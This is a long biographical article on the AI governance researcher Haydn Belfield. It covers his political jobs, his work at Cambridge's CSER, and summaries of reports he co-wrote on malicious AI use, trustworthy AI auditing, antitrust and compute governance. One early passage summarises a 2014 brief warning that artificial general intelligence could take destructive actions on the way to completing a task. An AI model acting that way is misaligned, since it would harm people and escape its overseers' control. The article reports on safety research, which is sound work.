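# Haydn Belfield: career in UK politics, at Cambridge and at Google DeepMind

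## Work for effective altruism groups and Labour MPs before 2017

Haydn Belfield is a British researcher on AI governance, meaning the rules, institutions and norms that shape how people build and use AI. He began as a fundraiser for a charity in Oxford, then worked for Labour MPs. In January 2017 he joined the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. He later moved to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. His later work often uses the terms "compute", meaning the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run AI systems, and "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, usually those that took the most compute to train.

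Most of the evidence for the years before 2017 comes from Belfield himself. In an interview that CSER published during the COVID-19 pandemic, he describes his early jobs in order but gives few dates, so they have to be dated from the public events he mentions.

### Oxford and the Centre for Effective Altruism

Belfield traces his interest in threats to human survival to Christmas 2003, when his parents gave him *Our Final Century*, a book on the subject by Martin Rees, the astronomer who later co-founded CSER. He took his first degree in philosophy, politics and economics at Oriel College, Oxford. One summer during the degree, he returned to the subject and read papers by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

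Belfield started work at the Centre for Effective Altruism on the last day of his final term. The centre's profile on the recruitment site CharityJob described effective altruism as a social movement whose members try to do as much good as they can, using evidence and reason to work out how. The centre ran Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice. Belfield remembers a small start-up in a basement under an estate agent's, with team meetings in the yard outside. By the time he left, it had grown a lot and moved into Oxford University offices.

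Belfield was the Centre for Effective Altruism's first Development Director, according to his staff biography at CSER. "Development" here means fundraising. 80,000 Hours' *The Centre for Effective Altruism is looking for a Director of Development* (2014) describes such a job as writing pitches and grant applications, finding major donors and maintaining relationships with them. The centre then had an annual budget of £300,000, mostly from wealthy individuals, and wanted to raise another £150,000 over the following year. The advertised salary was up to £40,000.

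The advert does not name Belfield and was probably not for the vacancy he filled. Applications closed in February 2014. Oxford's academic year ends in June, and by his own account he had left for Parliament in time to work on the Scottish referendum of September 2014. If he had started in June 2014, he would have had less than three months for all the growth he describes. He more likely joined in 2013 or earlier, in which case the centre may have been looking for his successor.

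Belfield also says that he contributed there to "influential reports like Unprecedented Technological Risks". That report, a short policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute (2014), has seven named authors, including Bostrom and the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Belfield is not one of them, so the claim rests on his word, and he does not say what he contributed.

The brief starts from nuclear weapons. Only six years passed between Einstein's warning letter to President Roosevelt and the bombing of Hiroshima, and the authors expected four newer technologies to catch governments out in a similar way:

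- Synthetic biology could let someone build a pathogen that is lethal, highly infectious and slow to show symptoms, a combination that natural selection tends to prevent.
- Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, could let a single country change conditions for everyone, with effects that scientists understand poorly.
- Distributed manufacturing, of which 3D printing is an early form, could let people make weapons at home, out of reach of arms control.
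- Artificial general intelligence, a system able to think and plan across all the areas that humans can, could give one group or nation a decisive advantage over the rest, or could take destructive actions on the way to completing a task.

A nuclear bomb needs rare uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard. The authors feared that the newer technologies, once developed, would not depend on any such scarce material.

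They also estimated the danger in dollars. If the world's annual output stays at $70 trillion and the future is discounted at 3% a year, all future economic activity is worth more than $2,000 trillion today. A 10% chance of catastrophe spread evenly over a century is about 0.1% a year. If a catastrophe destroyed a tenth of civilisation's value, the expected loss would be at least $200 billion a year. The arithmetic is right, but the result is proportional to the 10% figure, which comes from a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks, who were not a random sample. With a 0.1% chance over the century, the expected loss would be $2 billion a year.

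The paper argues that governments and markets neglect a loss that large mainly because safety from a global catastrophe is a public good. Everyone benefits from it, so a country that pays for it gets only a small part of the value. The paper also argues that nobody has experience of such events to learn from, that the costs of regulation fall on a few industries that can lobby against it, and that future generations have no vote. Its proposed remedies were mostly modest: an independent review modelled on the Stern Review of climate economics, an anonymous line for scientists to report safety concerns, compulsory insurance for dangerous research, and a requirement that DNA synthesis companies screen their orders.

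Belfield calls the brief "influential", which is hard to check. Beckstead and Ord, who had both worked on it, made a related case that year in *Managing existential risk from emerging technologies* (2014), published in the annual report of the government's Chief Scientific Adviser. This shows that they had access to government, but not that the brief changed anything.

### Parliament and the campaigns

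Belfield then worked in Parliament for, in his words, "a few different Labour MPs". According to his CSER biography, he was Senior Parliamentary Researcher to one who was in the Shadow Cabinet, the group of senior opposition MPs who each follow one part of government. His author page at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, lists the same job title. Neither biography nor the interview gives the MP's name, the policy area or the exact dates.

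Opposition frontbenchers have no civil servants, so a handful of staff do the research that a department would do for a minister. A job description from the Labour Party (2022), for a later and different post with the Shadow Leader of the House of Commons, covers research and analysis, help with the media, speech writing and liaison with the whips, who organise the party's votes. The subjects can vary widely. The Centre for Science and Policy at Cambridge profiled a researcher (not Belfield) for a Labour shadow minister whose brief included cybersecurity, social entrepreneurship, civil contingencies and open government.

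He also went on secondment to several election and referendum campaigns, according to CSER's biography. In the interview he lists the Scottish and EU referendums, the 2015 general election and two leadership campaigns, but does not say which candidates he worked for. He says that all of them "went pretty disastrously for Labour" and that he is not sure he helped much.

This is clearly true of the general election, which Labour lost, and of the EU referendum, in which voters chose to leave against the party's advice. It is less clearly true of the 2014 Scottish referendum. Labour campaigned against independence and was on the winning side, but eight months later it lost all but one of its Scottish seats. Belfield does claim to have influenced Labour policies during these years and contributed to the party's manifesto, presumably the one for 2015. He does not say which policies, and no other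 source confirms the claim.

### The Global Priorities Project and the report for Finland

In 2016 Belfield became a part-time Policy Associate at the Global Priorities Project in Oxford, which the Future of Humanity Institute describes as a joint project with the Centre for Effective Altruism, his first employer. There he worked on *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*. He says that the Finnish government commissioned it, and the acknowledgements thank Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs for funding the project. *Existential Risk* (2017) lists six authors, with Belfield fifth. Sebastian Farquhar led the work, but the text does not show who wrote which part.

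Belfield describes the report as a study of the security implications of emerging technologies, but it covers a much wider range of risks: nuclear war, extreme climate change, engineered pandemics, AI, global totalitarianism, natural events such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and dangers that nobody has yet thought of. The report also defines existential risk slightly more broadly than usual, as any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential rather than only extinction or unrecoverable collapse. This definition includes totalitarianism because, the report suggests, a long future under a brutal world regime could arguably be worse than extinction.

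The authors did not rank these risks. A note says outright that the order of the list implies no judgement about seriousness. They do argue that human-made risks probably outweigh natural ones, and they give estimates where they can find them:

- **Nuclear war.** In one model, an exchange of 4,000 weapons cools the planet by about 8°C and stops people growing food for four or five years.
- **Climate.** On a medium-high path of emissions, two economists put the chance of eventual warming of 6°C at around 10%, and of 10°C at around 3%.
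- **Pandemics.** Infectious disease accounts for only 31 of 833 recorded extinctions of plant and animal species since 1500, so a natural plague is unlikely to finish off humanity. An engineered one might, though making it would have been "close to impossible" at the time.
- **AI.** The median expert in a 2014 survey gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. The authors warned that the sample was small and perhaps biased, but thought superintelligence, a system better than humans at all relevant intellectual tasks, worth taking seriously.

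The report's moral argument comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the last two is much greater than the difference between the first two, because only the death of everyone also prevents all later generations from existing. The authors accept that reasonable people can reject this. They then rely instead on a principle that many governments already apply to nuclear waste, that future generations deserve as much protection as the present one.

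The team ranked proposals, starting with 107 ideas from its own brainstorming, a workshop in Oxford in February 2016, and a joint session that June between the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER. It removed duplicates and ideas that were too vague or too narrow. Each member then scored the rest separately, in random order, for difficulty, value and the resources already going towards them. The team kept the top 15, plus two from categories that would otherwise have dropped out. It cut these 17 to six after closer study, then to three, partly on advice from specialists.

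The method had a tilt. At workshops where participants rated possible objectives, the Future of Humanity Institute noted that direct measures, such as persuading a large country to stockpile six months of food and fertiliser, often scored lower than others. The organisers thought this might reflect the expertise in the room. The three proposals that survived are all about planning, rules and attention:

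1. **Governance of research into solar radiation management.** This technique cools the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere. If a country used it heavily and then stopped, the suppressed warming would return very fast. The authors wanted diplomats to work towards codes of conduct for research, and took no position on whether it was time to write rules for actual use. They conceded that even discussing the technique might weaken the will to cut emissions.
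2. **International plans and exercises for severe engineered pandemics.** Existing exercises dealt mainly with natural outbreaks, or with known germs such as smallpox, and mostly at national or regional level. The authors had a precedent for thinking that exercises work: partly because a smallpox exercise had gone badly, the US government bought enough vaccine in 2002 for every citizen. The obstacle is that countries would have to reveal their own defences to one another.
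3. **More international attention to existential risk as a whole.** The options ran from a UN General Assembly resolution and courses for diplomats to representatives for future generations and a UN office for existential risk. The authors were frank that every one of these could go ahead "and yet lead to no tangible results".

None of the three is about AI, and none of the six finalists dealt with it specifically. Belfield, who co-wrote the report, later made a career in AI governance.

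The report was launched at the Finnish Embassy in London in early 2017, around the time Belfield started at Cambridge. The University of Oxford's online announcement, *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report*, and an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, *World is facing existential risk, says Oxford University report* (2017), both listed pandemics, extreme climate change and nuclear war as three of the most pressing existential risks. The idea of a ranking may come from these articles. Farquhar told Cherwell that the team intended to work further with the Finnish government to put the recommendations into practice. Neither article reports that any government had adopted one, and it is unclear whether Finland later did.

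By then Belfield had found his next job. Later in 2016, he says, he saw that CSER was advertising for an Academic Project Manager with experience of policy, fundraising and research. He had done all three, working on policy in Parliament, raising money for the Centre for Effective Altruism and doing research for the Global Priorities Project. He explains the move by saying that extreme risks had fascinated him for 13 years, since the Christmas present from his parents, and that he thought he "might be in a position to usefully contribute".

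## Posts at Cambridge and work on UK policy, from 2017

CSER studies extreme risks, including pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI), also at Cambridge, works only on AI and its effects on society. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, dates LCFI to October 2016, three months before he arrived. His main post was at CSER, and his LCFI fellowship seems to have been an additional affiliation.

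### Titles, advice and degrees

The staff page *Haydn Belfield* at CRASSH, Cambridge's humanities research centre, lists him as CSER's Academic Project Administrator from January 2017 to June 2018. But CSER had advertised for an Academic Project Manager, and the University of Oxford's student profile *Haydn Belfield* gives him that title and Research Associate for the whole period since January 2017. "Administrator" may have been his first title, or CRASSH's name for the same job. He cannot have left CSER in June 2018, because he was still publishing from there in 2020 and 2021.

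Belfield was an Associate Fellow at LCFI by early 2020. The University of Cambridge's *Haydn Belfield*, a profile from his sixth year or so at CSER (about 2023), lists him as a Research Fellow at LCFI and co-chair of the Global Politics of AI Project. Two University of Oxford profiles list him as an Associate Fellow, though they are probably later, judging by their citation counts: over 1,300 in the Cambridge profile, over 1,500 in Oxford's first-person profile and over 2,400 in its student profile. He may have been promoted and then reused an old sentence in the Oxford profiles.

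According to his own biographies, CSER tripled in size while he was there, but they include no headcount, budget or account of how much he contributed to the growth. By the same accounts, he also advised the UK, US and Singaporean governments, the EU, the UN, the OECD and leading technology companies.

Written submissions support three of these claims. *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group*, by Avin and Belfield, commented on the EU's draft ethics guidelines for AI during a public consultation that ran from December to February. *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, by Kemp, Cihon and colleagues, with Belfield as the fourth of seven authors, is a proposal for international AI governance sent to a panel that the UN Secretary-General had set up in July 2018. The evidence to Parliament described below supports the UK claim. All of this was advice, but it was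 given in response to calls for views, which is a looser sense of "advised" than many readers would assume. The biographies give no details of the work for the US, Singapore or the OECD.

Belfield also went back to university. The author note in Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021) lists only his first degree, but a CSER biography written about a year later adds an MSc in Politics Research from Oxford and describes him as a doctoral student in international relations there. His thesis, "Bombs, Bugs, Bytes and Bots", is about why some arms control regimes work better than others. The title refers to nuclear, biological and cyber weapons, which governments have controlled with very different degrees of success, and to AI. Belfield asks what people trying to govern AI internationally can learn from the other three cases.

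None of his biographies shows that he has finished the doctorate. Oxford's student profile still listed him as a candidate in May 2026, but it also listed his old job at CSER, so his degree status may have been out of date too.

### The bargaining power of AI workers

In his 2020 paper, Belfield asked how the people who build AI had changed their employers' behaviour, and whether they could keep doing so. The paper opens with a quotation from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, where Belfield later worked. Hassabis advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet", since they were in short supply.

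The best-known case is Google's work on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme, which became public in March 2018. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. That spring, 50 researchers also announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected collaboration on autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said it would not work on them. Protests by tech workers against contracts with US immigration agencies had less clear results.

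Belfield offers two explanations. The first treats AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a term from political science for a network of experts who share beliefs and policy aims, and whose knowledge gives them authority. Nuclear scientists and strategists had this role in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Such groups tend to be persuasive when an issue is new and uncertain, they have access to decision-makers, and they get involved before the terms of the debate are settled. He thought AI researchers had all these advantages but would lose the last over time.

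The second explanation is bargaining power, which depends on how much each side can hurt the other by refusing to agree and how well it can withstand the consequences of refusing. AI specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, which shows how hard they were to replace. Google also depends on public goodwill, whereas a firm such as Palantir relies more on a few large clients. But few tech workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many of them quiet even after they left.

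An appendix adds a third idea, the veto player, someone whose consent is needed for any change. For American AI companies to work widely on autonomous weapons, the government, the managers and the staff would all have to agree. Belfield suggests that the government and the managers had thought they were the only two players.

He expected the workers' power to depend on the supply of specialists and on the workers' cohesion. Universities were training many more specialists (the UK alone was paying for 1,000 PhDs), which would weaken each worker's position unless demand grew as fast. Newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences also might not share the older members' norms.

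Both are sensible things to watch, but Belfield could not measure either in the paper. Its estimates of the number of AI specialists range from 22,400 to 300,000. Its best evidence that people would quit is a small survey in which 16% of British AI workers had left a company over products they thought harmful, compared with 5% of all tech workers. Belfield also chose his cases to illustrate activism, and most of them were successes. Without a similar set of failures, it is hard to tell which of his many factors led to success.

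### Competition law and cooperation on safety

Employees can restrain one company, but a company that holds back alone may fall behind its rivals. Rivals could avoid this by agreeing to be careful together, but competition law exists partly to stop rivals making agreements. Shin-Shin Hua, a competition lawyer, and Belfield asked how serious this obstacle is. Belfield had already written an unpublished paper in 2019 on antitrust objections to one of these agreements.

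They concentrate on Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. Its third exempts agreements that bring enough benefit, provided that consumers get a fair share, the restrictions go no further than necessary, and some competition survives. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and private lawsuits can cost more (one British claim against Mastercard was for £14 billion). The law covers any firm with customers in the EU, including American companies. Even if no regulator ever acted, uncertainty about the law could deter companies from making agreements.

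The paper examines 14 forms of cooperation. Most are fairly ordinary, such as exchanging information, setting common safety standards and monitoring one another. Two are meant for a time when AI is far more advanced:

- **The Assist Clause** comes from OpenAI's charter. The company promises that if a safety-minded rival gets close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing and help.
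- **The Windfall Clause** is a promise, made in advance, to share out profits if AI makes them extraordinarily large.

The Assist Clause is the most awkward of these, because one company agrees to stop competing with another, which is close to what Article 101 was written to prevent. The authors accept that a company honouring the clause might effectively have to shut down, and justify this sacrifice by the extreme risks of advanced AI.

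They nevertheless conclude that these arrangements "should not raise serious competition law concerns" if companies structure them carefully. A company can either design an agreement so that it falls outside the prohibition, or show that it qualifies for the exemption. They do not cover the EU's rules on mergers, state aid and the abuse of a dominant position, so an arrangement that meets these conditions could still be illegal. They also take no view on whether competition law is good or bad for AI governance overall. In a 2022 conference talk, Belfield went a little further and argued, according to CSER, that antitrust is also an important tool for governing AI.

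According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, AI companies still fear that working together on safety would bring scrutiny from American regulators. The article quotes Anthropic asking for "clarity on antitrust regulation". Hua and Belfield had argued that a problem under EU law would probably be a problem in the US too, but their drafting advice could not give companies the assurance that a regulator could.

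### Evidence on a British ARPA

In 2020 the UK government promised at least £800 million for a new research agency modelled on DARPA, the American defence agency that funds risky projects and counts the internet among its successes. The plan was a favourite of Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser. A committee of MPs asked for evidence on what the agency should do, and Bostrom, Belfield and Hilton submitted theirs in July 2020.

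They wanted it to work on biological risks, AI risks and better forecasting. COVID-19 had just shown how badly prepared the country was for unlikely disasters. They argued that much of the research needed to prepare for such disasters would fail, so it suited an agency that expected to fail often.

On pandemics, they pointed out that the available responses were either quick, like lockdowns, or highly effective, like vaccines, but never both. They hoped to change this with new technologies, including sensors that could detect any pathogen in the environment, faster production of antibody drugs, and screening of DNA orders that works on sequences shorter than 200 base pairs.

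Engineers could not test deep learning systems (AI that learns from large amounts of data) the way they test aircraft parts, so nobody could safely use these systems where a mistake might kill people. The submission proposed research on new testing methods and on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system will behave as intended. It also proposed work on spotting deepfakes and securing the supply of AI chips. To improve forecasting, it called for public prediction markets and regular reviews of how past forecasts had turned out.

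Much of the rest concerns how to run such an agency, and borrows from DARPA and from IARPA, its counterpart in American intelligence:

- Programme managers would decide alone what to fund, and would leave after a few years.
- Several teams would work on the same problem in parallel, with a review every six months to decide whether to carry on.
- About a quarter of each programme's budget would go on measuring whether it had worked.
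- The government would commit itself for at least ten years, so that long bets had time to pay off.

The authors also recommended prizes, which they called about ten times more cost-effective than ordinary projects. They gave no source for that figure.

Their precautions are less usual in a document of this type. Before starting a project, staff should ask whether they might regret developing the technology, for instance because an enemy could misuse it. An ethics body should review every proposal in advance. As a warning, the submission cites Agent Orange, the defoliant used in Vietnam, which it blames on programme officers in the early ARPA acting on their own. That example is in tension with the wish to give programme managers so much freedom. The ethics body could raise concerns, but the submission does not say whether it could stop a project.

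The MPs reported in February 2021. According to *Cummings's UK ARPA vision is 'brand in search of a product'* (Dunton, 2021), they supported the agency but thought the plans vague, and said it could have only one or two central missions. That objection also applies to the submission, which lists three focus areas and a series of further possibilities, from cognitive enhancement to nuclear winter and solar flares. £800 million would be little to divide among them.

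The government went ahead under a new name, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Hansard's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (First sitting)* (2021) records a Commons committee starting work on the bill that April, and Parliament passed it in 2022. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025), ARIA's chair and chief executive answered MPs' questions about what it had done.

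ARIA partly resembles what Belfield and his co-authors had asked for. The Act stops ministers from dissolving it for ten years. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme funds work on mathematical guarantees of how AI systems behave, which is close to the formal verification they had recommended. But they and the government were both copying DARPA, so some similarity was inevitable, and no source credits their submission with any of it.

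### Great British Cloud and BritGPT

Belfield's next proposal for British technology policy was *Great British Cloud and BritGPT*, a May 2023 briefing for Labour for the Long Term, a group that promotes long-term thinking in the Labour Party. Labour, whose MPs he had once worked for, was then in opposition. The briefing proposed a national cloud, meaning data centres whose computing power people can use over the internet, and a British language model of the kind that runs ChatGPT. The reasoning, given in the subtitle, was that the UK's industrial strategy for AI "must play to our strengths". The two proposals fit together because training a large model requires a great deal of computing power.

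Information Age reported that Onward, another think tank, had also called for a national "GB GPT", along with incentives to attract experts and a British system for evaluating AI.

The main objection is cost. Researchers at the University of Cambridge argued that the UK lacked the computing capacity and capital to build such models fast enough to compete with Google, Microsoft or OpenAI. They preferred tax breaks for businesses that build products with AI or use it in their existing work. In effect, they agreed with Belfield's subtitle that the UK should play to its strengths, but disagreed about what those strengths were. The Tony Blair Institute (2026) called a British equivalent of ChatGPT "a mistake" and proposed a national laboratory for open-source AI, whose models anyone could use and adapt.

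The argument for going ahead anyway is that depending on other countries also has drawbacks. In an editorial, The Guardian warned that data from the NHS and local councils would go into models built and trained abroad, with the profits going to American shareholders, and complained that the government was doing nothing to build a domestic cloud. This is a better argument for Belfield's cloud than for his model, because public data centres would be useful whichever models turned out best, while a national model that fell a year behind might find few users.

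Labour won the general election of July 2024 and has so far roughly followed that line, spending heavily on compute and not building a BritGPT. According to The Political Quarterly, its AI plan included a twentyfold increase in public compute and "growth zones" for data centres. In July 2025 the UK government published a roadmap that made compute a priority for its new Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British companies.

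The closest thing to a Great British Cloud is probably the purchase described in The Stack's *UK spending £250m on cloud in AI supercomputer expansion*. The government sought to buy £250 million of cloud computing from an outside provider, in addition to its supercomputers in Bristol, Cambridge and Edinburgh.

Funding grew in 2026. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* lists a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund from April and £750 million for a new supercomputing service in Edinburgh. In June the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced a further £1.1 billion for AI hardware. City AM's *Liz Kendall hails 'Brit-maxxing' as Labour bets £1.1bn on AI chip race* breaks this down into £750 million for a supercomputer, £400 million of orders for British chipmakers, £120 million for hardware innovation and £80 million for skills. These add up to more than £1.1 billion, apparently because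 the chip orders are part of the supercomputer money, as the University of Bristol describes them.

Little of this was aimed at frontier models. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy*, published in July 2026 as Andy Burnham became prime minister, found that those models and most of the world's compute were still in the United States.

No source traces Kendall's policy to Belfield's briefing, though her language was close to his. A government text on her April speech, reproduced in Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, included a promise to "back British strengths" in the parts of AI where the country could gain real leverage. Almost every industrial strategy includes a promise to play to a country's strengths. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024)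 cites the briefing, but Belfield co-wrote that paper.

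## Reports written with Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh

Belfield's student profile at the University of Oxford lists two key publications, one on the malicious use of AI, with 26 authors, and one on trustworthy AI development, with 59. Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin led both, and worked with Belfield on two more publications by 2024. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the two key publications but not the other two.

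### The three collaborators

Brundage was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Arizona State University when the first report came out in 2018. By April 2020 he had moved to OpenAI. He was still there in February 2024, when the last of the four publications appeared, and left later that year.

Avin listed CSER as an affiliation on all four reports, so he was Belfield's colleague as well as his co-author. They also co-wrote the response to the EU's draft ethics guidelines. It is unclear where Avin works now.

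Ó hÉigeartaigh was CSER's founding Executive Director. According to his profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he has a PhD in genomics, managed an Oxford programme on the impacts of future technology from 2011 to 2014, and then helped develop the Centre. He now directs AI: Futures and Responsibility, a Cambridge research programme. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, also lists him as the programme's director.

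The author lists suggest that Ó hÉigeartaigh was more a colleague of Belfield's than a co-author. He is 16th of 26 on the 2018 report and 42nd of 59 on the 2020 one, is not listed on the 2021 article, and is only thanked for his feedback in 2024. He was presumably senior to Belfield at CSER, but no source shows that he managed Belfield directly. The Global Politics of AI Project, which Belfield co-chaired, belongs partly to Ó hÉigeartaigh's programme.

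### The malicious use of AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. The report came out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, Belfield's second month at CSER. The authors are listed in order of contribution and he is 18th, so his part was probably small.

The report covers only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. It focuses on people who mean to cause harm and leaves out accidents, unemployment and races between companies.

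Much of their argument is about the labour an attack requires. An attacker usually has to choose between reaching many people and deceiving them well. An attacker can send a crude phishing email to a million addresses, but few recipients will fall for it. Spear phishing, in which the attacker researches one victim and writes a personal message, works better but takes hours of skilled work. If AI did the research and the writing, the attacker would no longer have to choose. More people could then carry out such attacks, more often, and against victims who were not previously worth the effort.

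The authors also expected attacks that people could not carry out unaided, such as steering every drone in a large swarm, and attacks on AI systems themselves. For instance, changing a few pixels in an image of a stop sign might make a self-driving car misread it.

They divided these threats into digital, physical and political security. Political security covers mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and fake video, which they found most worrying in authoritarian states.

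In one of their scenarios, Jackie manages a security robot that its manufacturer guarantees nobody can hack. An AI system works out from her online profile that she likes model trains, and a freelancer builds an attack around this. Jackie sees an advert for a train set at a nearby shop and asks for the brochure, which contains malware. When she next logs in to the robot's controls, the attackers get her password. The guarantee may have been honest, but it did not cover attacks on the person managing the robot. The scenario fits their general view that people will be harder to protect from manipulation than computers from hacking.

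Their four recommendations were broad:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.
2. AI researchers should take the possible misuse of their work seriously and warn the relevant people when they foresee it.
3. The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience of such problems, especially computer security.
4. A wider range of people should join the discussion.

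The more specific ideas were posed as questions for further research: whether researchers should delay publishing some results, whether companies should offer access to a model through a central service and keep the technical details private, and whether governments could monitor the hardware, talent, code and data that go into AI. Belfield and his co-authors returned to the question about hardware six years later.

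It is hard to trace any policy to the report. It recommended red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, and a US executive order of October 2023 required companies to give the government the results of such tests on their largest models. But computer security experts had used the method for years, so the idea could have come from many places.

### Claims that outsiders can check

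By 2020 more than 80 organisations had published principles for ethical AI, but outsiders had few ways to check whether the organisations followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues looked for ways to make such checks possible. Belfield, Brundage, Avin, Jasmine Wang and Gretchen Krueger were the lead authors and contributed equally. The other 54 authors supplied ideas, text or comments, and did not necessarily agree with everything in the report.

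The central idea of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* is the verifiable claim, a statement that could be false and for which people can offer evidence and arguments about how likely it is to be true. "Nobody can recover a customer's records from this model" qualifies, even if no test could settle it for certain, but "We care about privacy" is too vague. The report compares this with air travel, where passengers trust aircraft because of the laws, technology and institutions that keep them safe, and would be unwise to rely on the manufacturer's advertising.

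The report covers ten mechanisms for supporting such claims, four institutional, three in software and three in hardware.

Third-party auditing is the report's main institutional mechanism for checking AI companies' claims. Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret, including personal data and details that would help criminals, but secrecy also lets them avoid scrutiny. An independent auditor could see the material in confidence and say publicly whether a company's claims were true. The report acknowledged that nobody had yet established how to audit an AI system and that audits would need funding, so it recommended only a task force to study the options. One option was a "regulatory market", in which the government sets the result it wants and private organisations compete to provide the oversight.

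An audit trail, one of the software mechanisms, is a log of how people designed, tested and used a system. After a crash involving a self-driving car, investigators could use the log to trace the decision that caused it, much as they use flight recorders after plane crashes. The report called on standards bodies to specify what developers of safety-critical AI must record, and to publish those standards free of charge.

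The hardware example is the secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that protects the data and programs inside it even if an attacker has broken into the rest. iPhones use one to store data about their owner's face. Enclaves existed for ordinary processors and reduced performance only modestly. In one test, training a small image-recognition model inside an enclave took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data instead of 12.3, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%. But developers train the largest models on specialised chips, which had no enclaves, and adding them would require new investment for each chip design.

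*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) is a short article in the journal *Science* that condenses the report. Belfield is listed second of 12 authors because the five after Avin contributed equally and appear in alphabetical order. The article keeps seven of the ten mechanisms and leaves out all the hardware ones.

The paper is mostly a summary, with some additions. It uses Hua and Belfield's work on competition law to argue that an independent body could run audits or red-team exercises with less legal risk than rivals working together. It also insists that audits will build trust only if failing one has real consequences. It could now cite the European Commission's proposed AI Act, which included audit trails, third-party auditors and the sharing of incidents in which AI had caused harm. Companies have little reason to report their own failures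 if competitors stay silent, so a legal requirement could get them to report when goodwill probably would not.

Independent auditing has since become a much larger subject, but the difficulties the authors listed remain. In the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes auditors as a key part of plans to control frontier AI, but finds that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether the access Anthropic gives independent evaluators will lead to meaningful oversight.

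Miranda Bogen, who used to lead work on responsible AI at Meta, thinks that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that she wants audits that change what companies do, which is close to the point about consequences in the Science article. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that after a decade of work on responsible AI, the market still cannot distinguish it from an imitation. If that is right, the problem was correctly identified in 2020 but has not yet been solved.

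### The case for governing compute

In 2024 Belfield returned to hardware, a topic he and his co-authors had cut from the Science article, in a much longer paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. He was third of 19 authors and one of three corresponding authors, with Girish Sastry of OpenAI and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Brundage was fifth and Avin 16th. The paper is about compute governance, which means regulating AI by controlling computing power or using information about it. It sets out a dozen possible policies, and the authors disagreed about which, if any, would be desirable.

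They begin by observing that the most capable models need enormous amounts of compute. The amount that developers used to train notable systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, doubling about every six months. Chip performance per dollar was doubling only about every two years, so most of the growth came from companies buying more chips.

Compute also has four properties that make it easier to govern than the other things that go into AI:

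- It is detectable. A large training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre that can cover several football fields. One cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, would draw more than 25 megawatts.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. An algorithm is much harder to withhold, because anyone who has seen it can copy it. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed.
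- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and measure how many operations, or basic calculations, each one performs per second.
- Its supply is concentrated. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the advanced ones, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, made the lithography machines that TSMC needed.

The authors rated compute high on all four, and did not rate data, algorithms or talent high on any. These ratings are their own judgements, but the contrast between compute and algorithms is hard to dispute.

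Most laws deal with how people use a product, but Belfield and his co-authors argue for regulating the training of AI models because a finished model is too easy to copy. Running one copy takes far less compute than training the model did, so once someone has stolen or published it, regulators have little chance of finding every user. During training, a dangerous model is still large, expensive and in one place.

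They compare chips with uranium, which is also hard to produce and has both peaceful and dangerous uses. Governments have tracked uranium for decades with inspections, serial numbers and export controls. They accept that the comparison fails on an important point, because a stolen bomb design is of limited use without enriched uranium, whereas a stolen model already contains the results of its training.

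### What governments could do with it

The authors think compute could give governments three capacities. Visibility is knowing who is developing advanced AI, and how. Allocation is influencing who gets to develop it, for example by giving university researchers cheap access to supercomputers or by denying chips to a rival country. Enforcement is making people follow the rules.

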